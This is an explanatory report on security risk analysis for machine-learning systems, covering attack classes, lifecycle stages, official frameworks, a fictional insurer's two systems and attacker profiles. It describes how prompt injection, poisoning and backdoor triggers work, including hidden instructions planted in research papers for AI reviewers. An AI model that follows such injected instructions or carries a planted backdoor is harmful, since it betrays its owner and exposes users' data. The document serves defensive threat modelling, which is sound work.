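# Security risk analysis for machine-learning systems: attackers, data, hosting and public access

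## What can be attacked in a machine-learning system

Security risk analysis of a machine-learning system means finding out who might attack the system, what they could reach, what they would gain and what its owner would lose. Most of its method comes from ordinary computer security, but it also covers attacks on the model itself, made through its training data or the inputs people send it.

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. During training, an algorithm runs the examples through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. Anyone who has the weights can run and study the model without restriction. Inference means running the trained model on new inputs. A predictive model returns a label or a score, such as the chance that an insurance claim is fraudulent,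 while a language model returns text. Most organisations that use a language model adapt one that another company has trained rather than train their own from scratch. They can train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), place standing instructions ahead of the user's text (a system prompt), or connect it to a retrieval store, a set of documents that the system searches for material to pass to the model with the question.

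### From design to retirement

The life of a machine-learning system has six stages. In design, the owner decides what the model is for, which data it needs and what other software will act on its output. Data collection covers gathering, cleaning and labelling examples, which owners often buy or download from others. The training stage produces the weights and includes testing before release. Deployment makes the model available to users or other programs. During operation, the model runs inference on live inputs, and the owner usually returns to earlier stages to retrain it on newer data. At retirement, the owner switches the system off and has to dispose of the weights, datasets, logs and backups. This stage is easy to forget, but weights left on an old server reveal as much about the training data as they did in service.

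Other authors divide the lifecycle differently. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government body that advises organisations on computer security, uses five stages in its *Machine learning principles* and groups data collection and training under "development". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mostly uses two stages, training and deployment, with "deployment" covering everything that happens once the model is in use.

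### What an attack can damage

Computer security has long sorted harm under three properties, and they carry over to models without much strain.

Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can learn it. It fails when a chatbot trained on customers' letters repeats one customer's address to another. Integrity means that data and outputs are free of unauthorised interference. It fails when a fraudster rewords a claim until the model scores it as honest. Availability means that legitimate users get timely and reliable service. It fails when somebody sends a model so many slow-to-process inputs that genuine requests time out.

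Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where security writers traditionally use "confidentiality", and they apply it both to secrets about the model and to personal data in its training set. For generative systems they add a fourth kind of harm, misuse, in which a user gets around the owner's restrictions on what the model will produce. Misuse could be classed as an integrity violation, since the system no longer behaves as its owner intended. The argument for a separate category is that the victim is often neither the owner nor another user. For example, a person who gets instructions for a crime from a company's chatbot may leave the company's data and service untouched.

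### The classes of attack

Researchers call the attacks below adversarial machine learning. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers were fooling spam filters in 2004, and by 2006 they had poisoned software that learned to recognise computer worms. Many recent surveys date the field from 2014, but *AML* (Tekeste, 2026), a review of twenty years of the literature, treats that date as a misconception.

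*Evasion* is crafting an input that makes a trained model err in the attacker's favour, without changing the model itself. The textbook example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. Real attempts tend to be cruder. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of somebody else.

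*Poisoning* is altering training data so that the model misbehaves. The model may perform worse in general, or fail only on a few inputs the attacker cares about. Tampering with the weights or the training code can have the same effect, and NIST's taxonomy classifies this as model poisoning.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour activated by a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase or a small square of white pixels. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning. Because the trigger hardly ever appears in normal use, the model can pass its owner's tests and perform well for months.

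*Membership inference* is working out whether a given record was in the training data. If the training set consists of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals a person's diagnosis.

*Training-data extraction* recovers actual records or text from the model, which is possible because models memorise some of their training examples. Sources define a related attack, model inversion, differently. The NCSC uses the term for extracting samples of the training data, whereas Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for reconstructing a typical member of a class, such as a face that resembles those in the training set but is not any one of them.

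In *model extraction*, an attacker copies a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. The copy is valuable in itself, but the attacker often wants it to prepare another attack.

*Prompt injection* is text that a language model is given as data but follows as instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it in a web page, email or document, which the system later feeds to the model while serving someone else. Both forms work because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, much like SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a form field. Prompt injection can also overlap with data poisoning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) notes that poisoned data may contain text that a model mistakes for an instruction.

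In a *resource exhaustion* attack, an attacker sends inputs that make a model use far more computing time or energy than usual. This makes other users wait and raises the owner's costs.

The table sets these classes against the six stages, following the access requirements that Vassilev and colleagues give.

| Attack | Lifecycle stage | Access the attacker needs | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
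| Evasion | Operation | Control over an input | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Data collection, training, later retraining | Some of the training data, or the weights or training code | Integrity, availability |
| Backdoor | Planted in data collection or training, triggered in operation | Training data, weights or code, and afterwards an input | Mainly integrity |
| Membership inference | Operation | Queries | Confidentiality |
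| Training-data extraction | Operation | Queries | Confidentiality |
| Model extraction | Operation | Queries, or physical traces such as electromagnetic emissions | Confidentiality |
| Direct prompt injection | Operation | Queries | Any of the three |
| Indirect prompt injection | Operation | A document or page that the system will read | Any of the three |
| Resource exhaustion | Operation | Queries | Availability |

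Most of the attacks in the table require only what an ordinary user has. Many people can therefore attempt them, but how well each one works depends heavily on the model, the data and the number of queries the attacker can make. The backdoor attack differs from the others because the attacker must reach the system twice, once to plant the behaviour and once to trigger it.

### How much the attacker knows

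Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with open-box access has full knowledge of the model's weights, architecture (how its parts fit together) and training data. An attacker with closed-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Much of the literature calls these "white-box" and "black-box" access, and uses "gray-box" for anything in between.

An attacker's access to a model can fall anywhere between fully closed and fully open. Even among closed systems, a service that returns only a yes or no reveals less than one that adds a confidence score, because an attacker can use the score to check whether a small change to the input brought the attack closer to success. In intermediate cases, an attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or have the weights but not the training data. With language models, a single fact can help an outsider.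 The NCSC warns that if people know which open model a service builds on, they can develop an attack on that public model and then try it on the service.

What an attacker knows about a system is separate from what they can change in it. A contractor who labels training records can poison a model without knowing anything about its architecture, while a researcher with a full copy of the weights may have no way to alter the version in service. An attacker's knowledge can also grow, since a successful model extraction or one leaked file can give a closed-box attacker almost as much knowledge as an open-box one.

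Vassilev and colleagues call closed-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interfaces that every customer has, and they justify studying open-box attacks mainly as a test against the worst case. That seems right for a model whose weights stay secret, but when the weights are openly published, attackers already have the access that the worst case assumes.

### Why ordinary software is a poor guide

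In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them. A trained model's rules come from its data, so anyone who creates, processes or labels that data directly influences what the model does, according to the NCSC. Tampering with the data can therefore have the same effect as tampering with code, but reading the program will not reveal the change.

Testing also gives less assurance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, an account of the NCSC's advice, mentions that a model may face billions of possible inputs, which makes checking its behaviour on all of them close to impossible. A form with ten fields and ten possible values in each already allows ten billion combinations, and free text allows vastly more. A passed test is evidence about the inputs tested and, less firmly, about similar ones, but an attacker looks for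 inputs that are unlike those tested.

Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms. Developers tend to adopt defences because they appear to work, and these defences sometimes stop working when someone finds a better attack. In one exercise, researchers got round thirteen published defences against evasion.

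Retraining can also be attacked. Each new version of a model is in effect a new program, so a security assessment of one version may not hold for a later one. Some systems that learn continually produce several versions a day. The best-known example of an attack on such a system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations as they happened. Users poisoned its training data through those conversations, and Microsoft took it down in less than 24 hours.

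Machine-learning systems still face the older threats, because models run on servers, are stored in files and are accessed through password-protected accounts. An intruder who steals an administrator's login can copy the weights without using model extraction. An attacker can also abuse the process by which software packs and unpacks a saved model, without changing the model's behaviour. The Straits Times article *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reported on a speech that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had prepared for 3 November 2026. Horne expected a steep rise in incidents because, in his view, attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at great scale, not because they have new ways of attacking. For an organisation that has left its storage open, securing it is a higher priority than studying prompt injection.

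### Two official classifications

Two government bodies have published classifications that an analyst can use as a checklist. NIST's is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2 E2025). It separates predictive from generative systems and describes each attack by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Capabilities are the most useful part for risk analysis, because an organisation can check which ones its staff, suppliers and users each have. For generative systems there are four: control of training data, control of the model, the ability to send queries, and control of an outside resource that the model will read.

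The NCSC's paper, *Understanding adversarial attacks against Machine Learning and AI* (2026), starts from what attackers do and what they want. According to Digital Watch's summary, *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the paper has seven classes of attack. Two involve training, either by poisoning the training data or by maliciously training the model itself. Two more manipulate a model's inputs or its artifacts (usually saved files such as the weights). The other three are hardware attacks, model inversion and model characterisation, which, judging by its name, means working out what kind of model is in use.

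A table in the paper links each class to one or more of eight goals. These include reconnaissance (gathering information about a target before attacking it), degrading performance, wasting resources, embedding hidden behaviours, evading detection, extracting data and gaining wider access to the system.

The two schemes partly overlap. Training data poisoning is the same in both. Model input manipulation presumably covers both evasion and prompt injection, which would fit the NCSC's earlier practice of treating prompt injection as a form of evasion. The British scheme has a separate class for hardware, while NIST mentions attacks through hardware only in passing and leaves attacks on the platform to conventional security. NIST also limits the term "adversarial machine learning" to attacks on the statistical, data-based side of a system, while the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) extends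 it to hardware, software, workflows and supply chains. The wider definition is safer for an organisation assessing its own system, because an attack does the same damage however it is classified.

The attacker goals in the NCSC's paper help explain why someone would attack a machine-learning system, which NIST's attacker capabilities do not. According to Digital Watch's account of the paper, standard security controls remain the foundation of defence, and many measures specific to machine learning are not yet mature or widely used.

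### Risk

A risk analysis needs more than a list of possible attacks. Vassilev and colleagues at NIST define risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be. An attack often rates high on one and low on the other. Somebody will try prompt injection on a shop's public chatbot because anyone can, but if the chatbot knows only the opening hours and can do nothing except answer, the shop stands to lose little beyond some embarrassment. Theft of model weights from a well-guarded server may be improbable and still deserve more attention if those weights would expose medical records. Vassilev and colleagues do not say how much risk is tolerable, because that depends on the organisation and the use.

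## Setting the scope: assets, lifecycle stages and consequences

Before an organisation can judge how much risk it can tolerate, it needs to describe what the system consists of, where its data comes from and goes, and what would happen if the system failed. A fictional insurer with two very different systems can serve as an example.

System A estimates whether a claim is fraudulent. It is a classifier that the insurer trained on 2 million past claims and runs on its own servers. Only staff use it, but claimants shape its inputs because they write the claims.

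System B is a chat assistant open to the public. The insurer started from an open-weight language model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights, and fine-tuned it on 40,000 customer conversations. The assistant runs in a public cloud, on computers rented from a provider, and draws on a retrieval store of policies and customer records.

### Drawing the data flow

The analyst first draws every person, program and store that handles the system's data, with arrows showing which way the data moves. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parties or programs that the owner trusts to different degrees. At each boundary, the analyst asks what harmful material could come in and what private material could go out.

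In System A, a claimant's account enters through a claim form and goes into the claims database. A script turns each claim into the values that the classifier reads, the classifier returns a score, and a claims handler decides whether to pay or investigate. The diagram needs a boundary at the claim form as well as around the servers, because what a claimant writes reaches the classifier even though no outsider can log in to the servers. It also needs an arrow from claim outcomes back to the training data, because the insurer uses each outcome as a label the next time it retrains the classifier. If the classifier passes a false claim and nobody investigates it, that claim enters the new training set marked as honest.

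In System B, a customer's question goes to an application in the cloud. The application searches the retrieval store, combines the question, the search results and the system prompt into one text, and sends that text to the model. The reply goes back to the customer and a copy goes into a log. Boundaries separate the public from the application, the insurer from the cloud provider, and the insurer from the developer of the original model.

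A further boundary separates one customer's records from another's. It is easy to miss because all the records sit in the same store. The model cannot enforce this boundary reliably because of prompt injection, so the software that fetches the records has to filter out those the customer may not see before passing any to the model.

### Listing the assets

The diagram provides most of the entries for an inventory. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, requires an inventory that also records how the assets connect to and depend on one another. The NCSC wants every dataset and model to have an owner who is responsible for managing it securely throughout its life, ideally somebody who helped to create it. The insurer's inventory might begin like this:

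| Asset | System A | System B | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 2 million past claims | 40,000 customer conversations | A: head of claims; B: head of customer service |
| Labels | Recorded outcome of each claim | Staff replies that the model learned to imitate | A: fraud investigation manager; B: head of customer service |
| Weights | Trained by the insurer | Downloaded, then changed by fine-tuning | Lead data scientist |
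| Prompts | None | System prompt | B: product manager |
| Data looked up in use | The claim under review | Policies and customer records | A: head of claims; B: customer records manager |
| Logs | Scores and staff decisions | Questions, retrieved text and replies | Security manager |
| Credentials | Staff and administrator accounts | Cloud administrator accounts, and the account that reads the retrieval store | Security manager |
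| Pipelines | Scripts that prepare claims, retrain the model and release it | Fine-tuning scripts, and the job that updates the retrieval store | Lead engineer |

Labels have their own row because the people who produce them often don't hold the data. Pipelines, the automated steps that turn data into a working model, matter because anyone who can change one can change the next version of the model without opening the weights file. Logs are easy to overlook, but System B's will gradually fill with customers' personal details. The inventory should list exactly what the account that reads the retrieval store can access, since ETSI requires owners to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

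Datasets and models need separate entries because, as the NCSC points out, a model can be trained on several datasets and each dataset can be used for several models. If the insurer found tampered records among its 2 million claims, it would need to know whether a pricing model had also been trained on them.

Each entry should also cover the whole lifecycle, because copies accumulate. A data scientist may have put claims on a test machine during design, and a backup may outlast the system by years. ETSI allows non-public training data only in training and development environments. The NCSC recommends recording how long to keep each dataset and how to destroy it. This is much easier to decide when the dataset is new than after its creator has left. The NCSC also warns that a project begun in a loosely secured research environment may carry weaknesses that are hard to remove later.

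### Recording what comes from outside

System B depends on a model that somebody else trained on data the insurer has never seen. Even System A, which the insurer built, relies on third-party software libraries. The inventory should identify each outside component, its version and its supplier. Several standard documents can help with this.

A model card is a short structured description of a model. For security purposes, the NCSC suggests that it name the training dataset, a contact person, the intended scope and the known limitations. It should also contain a cryptographic hash of the weights, which is a short code that is computed from the weights file and changes if the file is altered. A data card describes a dataset's collection method, sensitivity, maintainer and intended uses and, for labelled data, the number of examples with each label. A machine-learning bill of materials combines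 information about models and datasets in one machine-readable document, which an owner can use to list all the open-source and third-party parts of a system.

ETSI asks for some details that these documents may lack. Developers who train on public data have to record where they got it and should include the web address and time of collection. People usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all, and this record lets a developer check whether a page now known to be poisoned was in the training set. ETSI also recommends logging changes to system prompts, since changing a few words can affect how an assistant treats every customer.

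However, the documents are often poor evidence. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) reviewed research on how developers document their models and found that the established formats usually leave security out. Appel cites a 2022 study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a model card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had a completed section on risks, limitations and biases. Appel proposes adding a security section to the existing formats. That would help, but the section's quality would depend on who filled it in. In another study Appel cites, 24% of the practitioners interviewed had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned.

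An analyst should treat a supplier's card as a list of claims to check and a blank field as an unknown. ETSI requires that anyone who plans to use a released model rerun its evaluations. An operator that chooses a poorly documented component must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add compensating controls.

### Training, fine-tuning or calling a supplier's model

The scope changes with how much of the model an organisation makes for itself.

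| | Trains its own model | Fine-tunes an open-weight model | Calls a supplier's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assets it holds | Training data, labels, weights, training pipeline | Fine-tuning data, adapted weights, prompts, fine-tuning pipeline | Prompts, any retrieval store, logs, the key to the supplier's service |
| What comes from outside | Software libraries and any bought data | The original model, with whatever it learned from its training data | The model, its hosting and its updates |
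| What it must ask others for | The origin of bought data | Documentation, hashes and test results for the original model | Security assurances, data retention terms, notice of changes |

ETSI assigns duties by role. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, a system operator deploys and maintains one, and a data custodian controls data permissions and integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. The insurer holds all three for both systems, because fine-tuning counts as adapting a model. A company that only calls a supplier's model is clearly an operator. If it also writes a system prompt and connects a retrieval store, it has arguably adapted a system and taken on a developer's duties too.

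Calling a supplier's model shortens the inventory, but it does much less to reduce the consequences of failure. If the insurer replaced System B's model with a supplier's, the retrieval store would hold the same customer records, and copies of some of them would go to the supplier. The insurer would also lose control over when the model changed. ETSI recommends that operators get assurance that outside parties can deal with the risks those parties are responsible for. It also recommends that developers help operators prepare for changes, for example by offering versions that stay unchanged.

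The scope should also include functions that the system does not need. ETSI gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that uses only one. If System B's model could read images, the insurer should either switch that ability off or include it in the analysis.

### If the error rate jumped

The NCSC asks for a high-level threat model in principle 1.2 of its *Machine learning principles*, "Model the threats to your system". This is a written statement of an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and access, which the owner refines during development. The NCSC also asks what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose for any reason. The cause could be an attack, unfamiliar inputs or data drift, a change in the world that leaves the training data out of date. An owner can work through much of this question before knowing anything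 about attackers, because a wrongly paid claim costs the same whatever caused the error.

The NCSC suggests using confidentiality, integrity and availability to explore the effects on the wider system. For the insurer, that might produce the following scenarios:

| Property that fails | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Details of past claims, including injuries, leak | A stranger receives a customer's record |
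| Integrity | The insurer pays false claims and investigates honest claimants | Customers rely on wrong statements about their cover |
| Availability | Staff check every claim by hand and payments slow down | Customers telephone instead |

Noticing that a model is making more errors is the harder problem. The NCSC warns that an owner cannot rely on the model to detect this itself. For example, a classifier that has started to miss a type of fraud gives fraudulent claims of that type low scores, as it does with honest claims.

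Suppose the insurer receives 4,000 claims a week, of which 80 are fraudulent. System A normally flags 60 of the 80, along with 200 honest claims, so it makes 220 mistakes and is right 94.5% of the time. Then some fraudsters learn how to word a claim so that it passes. The system now catches only 30 fraudulent claims a week, and the number it misses rises from 20 to 50. Yet accuracy falls only to 93.75%, and the number of flagged claims falls from 260 to 230, which could easily happen in a quiet week.

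In practice the insurer could not even calculate the accuracy, because it would not know which of the unflagged claims were false. It could find out by investigating a random sample of them. If it checked 100 a week for ten weeks, it would find about five frauds in normal conditions and about thirteen after the change. The insurer would therefore need roughly ten weeks to be fairly sure that something was wrong, and by then it would have missed about 300 more false claims than usual. A larger sample would shorten the delay but take more of the investigators' time.

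Customers can see System B's mistakes but can't be relied on to report them. Someone who receives another person's record may keep quiet, and someone who is wrongly told that a policy covers floods may not find out until their house floods. The insurer could test the assistant every day with a fixed set of questions with known answers, and have staff read a sample of the logs. Having the same model grade its own replies would be a weak check, because whatever caused the original error could also affect the grading.

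Ordinary security monitoring may not fill the gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop of more than 400 participants, which found that tools for monitoring networks, devices and logins may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. The resulting report stressed the value of detailed records of models, data sources and outside dependencies, so the inventory will also be useful when something goes wrong.

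Finally, principle 1.2 concerns what the rest of the system would do if the model failed. The NCSC suggests controls outside the model, such as fixed if-then rules. The insurer could send every claim above a certain amount to a person, whatever its score. An earlier version of the guidance, the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), acknowledges that such limits can also reduce the benefit of using a model. The insurer should also check that its fallback would work, since a plan to review claims by hand is of little use if the people who used to do it have left.

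### Deciding which attacks matter

Under Principle 1.4, "Analyse vulnerabilities against inherent ML threats", analysts revise the first threat model to account for specific attacks and defences. They can find a current list of attacks in the draft new edition of NIST's attack taxonomy (NIST, 2026), which was released on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, which can take actions as well as answer questions.

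Some attacks will matter more than others in any given system, and the NCSC names four variables that affect which ones:

- **Data source.** System A learned from accounts that claimants wrote, some of them dishonest. System B combines the insurer's own conversations with whatever the original developer used.
- **Data sensitivity.** Both systems handle personal information, but only System B is designed to pass some of it to members of the public.
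- **Environment.** This covers development as well as deployment. System A runs on the insurer's own servers and System B in a cloud that the insurer shares with strangers.
- **Wider application and consequences of failure.** System A influences who gets paid. System B influences what customers believe about their cover, and can expose their records.

The NCSC introduces these as examples, and they omit who can send inputs and how many inputs they can send. It covers user access under principle 1.2, where it says that a web-hosted system with public source code may need more defences than a closed one behind a controlled interface. For the insurer, user access may be the largest difference between the two systems, so it should be a fifth variable.

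The NCSC illustrates principle 1.4 with a chat assistant close to System B. If the assistant accepts any input, an attacker could use prompt injection to reach its instructions or private data. The NCSC advises filtering inputs and limiting the model's access to sensitive data. Limiting access seems more dependable, because the NCSC concedes elsewhere in the document that restrictions on prompts cannot rule out an attack.

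Principle 1.4 also calls for a formal security review before release, and for the team to think like an attacker at regular intervals and whenever it makes an important design decision.

### What laws and standards require

As of December 2026, few organisations are legally required to carry out a security analysis specifically for machine learning, though several official documents recommend one. The NCSC's principles are guidance, and the UK government's January 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, whose principles include evaluating threats, is voluntary. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the ETSI standard builds on that code.

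ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. Organisations that claim to meet it must ("shall") analyse threats and manage security risks, and repeat this when they introduce or change a setting. The standard only recommends ("should") that threat modelling cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and membership inference. Omitting those attacks would defeat the purpose of a standard for AI, but an organisation could do so and still claim to have met the requirement.

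Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, and it names data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It does not prescribe a threat analysis, but a provider could hardly choose suitable defences without one. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. The National Law Review reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. For systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association.

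The delay probably makes little difference to the insurer. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers insurance only where a system assesses risk or sets prices for life and health cover, and its entry on credit exempts fraud detection. On that reading neither system is high-risk, although System B could become so if the insurer let it quote prices for health policies. System B is already subject to the Act's transparency rules, which include a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The law firm COBALT points out that these rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

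In the United States, NIST is preparing a voluntary guide that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, in December 2025. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and withstanding attacks that use AI. Its tables give each security outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

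NIST planned to follow this with a fuller public draft in 2026, but its project page for the *Cyber SI Profile* lists only the preliminary draft, with the status "Reviewing Comments". MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that the new name reflects the Trump administration's practice of calling AI "super intelligence". An organisation that wants a settled list of requirements now would do better to start with ETSI's.

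## Identifying who would attack and why

The inventory lists what the insurer could lose, and the data-flow diagram shows where outsiders and staff can reach it. To judge which losses are likely, the analyst also needs to know who would want to cause them. A claimant seeking a larger payment and a thief seeking free computing time would choose different assets and routes, so a measure that stops one may have no effect on the other.

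### Building a profile

An attacker profile covers six factors: motive, gain, cost, skill, access and tolerance of being caught.

Motive is the reason for attacking, such as money, curiosity or a grudge. Gain is what success would be worth to the attacker, which may be far less than the owner loses. Someone who tricks System B into revealing a stranger's injury may gain only a screenshot, while the insurer has to deal with the stranger and perhaps a regulator. Cost covers money, equipment and time. Skill is separate from cost because one person can work out a technique and sell it to people who could not have found it themselves. Access is what the attacker can reach before breaking any rule. Tolerance of being caught depends on what the attacker would lose. A policyholder has to put a name and address on a claim, whereas a criminal in another country may risk only an email account.

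For attackers who want money, the analyst can combine most of these factors. An attack is worth attempting if

*p* × *G* > *C* + *q* × *L*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *C* the cost, *q* the chance of being caught and *L* the loss if caught.

Suppose a false claim for $4,000 costs $200 to prepare, and the fraudster would lose $2,000 if caught. System A normally flags 60 of every 80 fraudulent claims. If investigators prove fraud in every flagged claim, *p* is 25% and *q* is 75%, so the expected gain is $1,000 and the expected cost is $1,700. Once fraudsters learn the wording that lets 50 of the 80 through, the expected gain rises to $2,500 and the expected cost falls to $950. The fraud is then profitable, and whoever found the wording can also sell it.

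The formula is useful for working out what a defence would change, although real fraudsters rarely know these probabilities and some attackers don't want money. For example, investigating a random sample of unflagged claims raises *q*, while sending every large claim to a person reduces the *G* that a fraudster can get past the model alone.

### Attackers on record

Spammers and fraudsters have attacked filters for as long as filters have existed. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes how Facebook's spam detector deals with them. The detector has four layers, and the first ones block attacks at scale, such as sending many variants to see which gets through. Few messages reach the last layer, which uses the most complex models. Because the verdict is delayed and draws on several layers, a spammer may never learn which attempt failed or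 why.

Other criminals steal access to a model and resell it, a practice that security companies call LLMjacking. Running a large language model is expensive, and the victim pays for what the thief's customers use. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe decoy servers that looked like exposed AI systems, set up by their company, Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026. Some of the activity belonged to an operation that divided up the work of finding exposed servers, checking that the access worked, and selling it through a marketplace. Cohen and Fogel explain on a companion page that the sessions came from several groups, so the total does not measure the size of that operation. Organisations that consider themselves uninteresting can still be targets,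 because a thief who wants computing time has no reason to care whose it is.

A competitor wants a model's abilities without paying to develop them. The main recent examples are the distillation campaigns that AI developers reported in 2026, in which competitors trained their own models on the outputs of a developer's model. A company with customers and a reputation has more to lose from exposure than a criminal gang, so it will probably prefer methods that look like ordinary use.

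States can pursue attacks that would never earn back the money spent on them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. It also cites an intrusion that Google disclosed in 2010 and traced to China, in which the hackers could have altered source code. Similar access today might let an intruder change a training pipeline. Fox writes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2026 International AI Safety Report recorded state-level groups using AI to carry out partly autonomous attacks.

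Insiders include contractors and trusted customers as well as employees. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone leaked a model that was among the most capable of its time. The models came from Meta, in 2023, and the French company Mistral, in 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Mistral had already supplied the file, so that person needed no hacking skill.

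Pranksters want amusement and an audience. The Twitter users who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive tweets in 2016 risked almost nothing, and there were many of them, so threatening to punish them would have achieved little.

Researchers attack systems to learn how they fail. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) sorts published "real-world" attacks by what would limit their risk in practice. One limit is that the attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants. Another is that academics carried it out without malice, sometimes against systems in commercial use. Such an attack proves that a weakness exists, but it is often unclear who else would want to exploit it. Publication can also give less skilled people a method to copy.

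Ordinary users may not see themselves as attackers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers, some in white text, for AI reviewers to give a favourable review. One co-author defended the instructions as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI. A claimant who copies a phrase from an online forum because it "gets claims through" may also see nothing wrong with doing so.

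For the insurer, the profiles might look like this:

| Attacker | Likely aim | Access at the start | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Payment of false claims through System A | Claim form | Prosecution |
| Reseller of access | Use of System B's rented computers | Public internet | Little, if anonymous and abroad |
| Competitor | A copy of System B's behaviour | Public chat | Lawsuit, lost reputation |
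| State | Records about particular people | Whatever it can break into or buy | Diplomatic trouble |
| Insider | Records to sell, or a friend's claim approved | Staff account | Job, prosecution |
| Prankster | An embarrassing reply to post online | Public chat | Almost nothing |
| Researcher | A publishable finding | Public chat | Possible legal threats |
| Ordinary claimant | A faster or larger payment | Claim form | A refused claim |

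### Do attackers use sophisticated methods?

Much academic work on evasion relies on gradients. A gradient shows, for each part of an input, which way and how strongly a small change would move the model's output. Anyone with the weights can calculate it and use it to search for a tiny change that reverses the model's decision. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use much simpler tactics, and that this is why security practitioners have not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning.

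Apruzzese and colleagues began by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the model was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers found pages that got past the model with simple tricks known for decades.

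In a 2021 contest, teams modified phishing pages to get past a closed-box detector in as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries alone would therefore have missed the time people spent, which was much of what the attack required. Researchers seldom count this time. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none included human effort.

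The phishing study could have missed well-made attacks because its experts saw only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A page that left the detector confidently wrong would never have reached them. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that attackers avoid gradients.

Later work has mostly repeated their point. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to software that detects network intruders. Outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients and usually cannot query it, so the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. But an attacker without gradients can still search methodically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who repeatedly tries random changes to a file and keeps the most promising one. This is much the same strategy as a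 gradient attack, except that the attacker finds useful changes by guessing instead of calculating them.

An analyst who counted only known incidents would systematically underestimate capable, well-resourced attackers. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by capable groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

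This objection is strongest for states and other groups that are patient and want to stay hidden. It applies less to pranksters, who publicise their successes. Fraud falls in between, since a company notices some of its losses but may never connect them to its model. The insurer should deal first with attacks that need few resources, because they are common and anyone can attempt them. But a lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that a capable group would not attack the insurer.

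### What incident records can show

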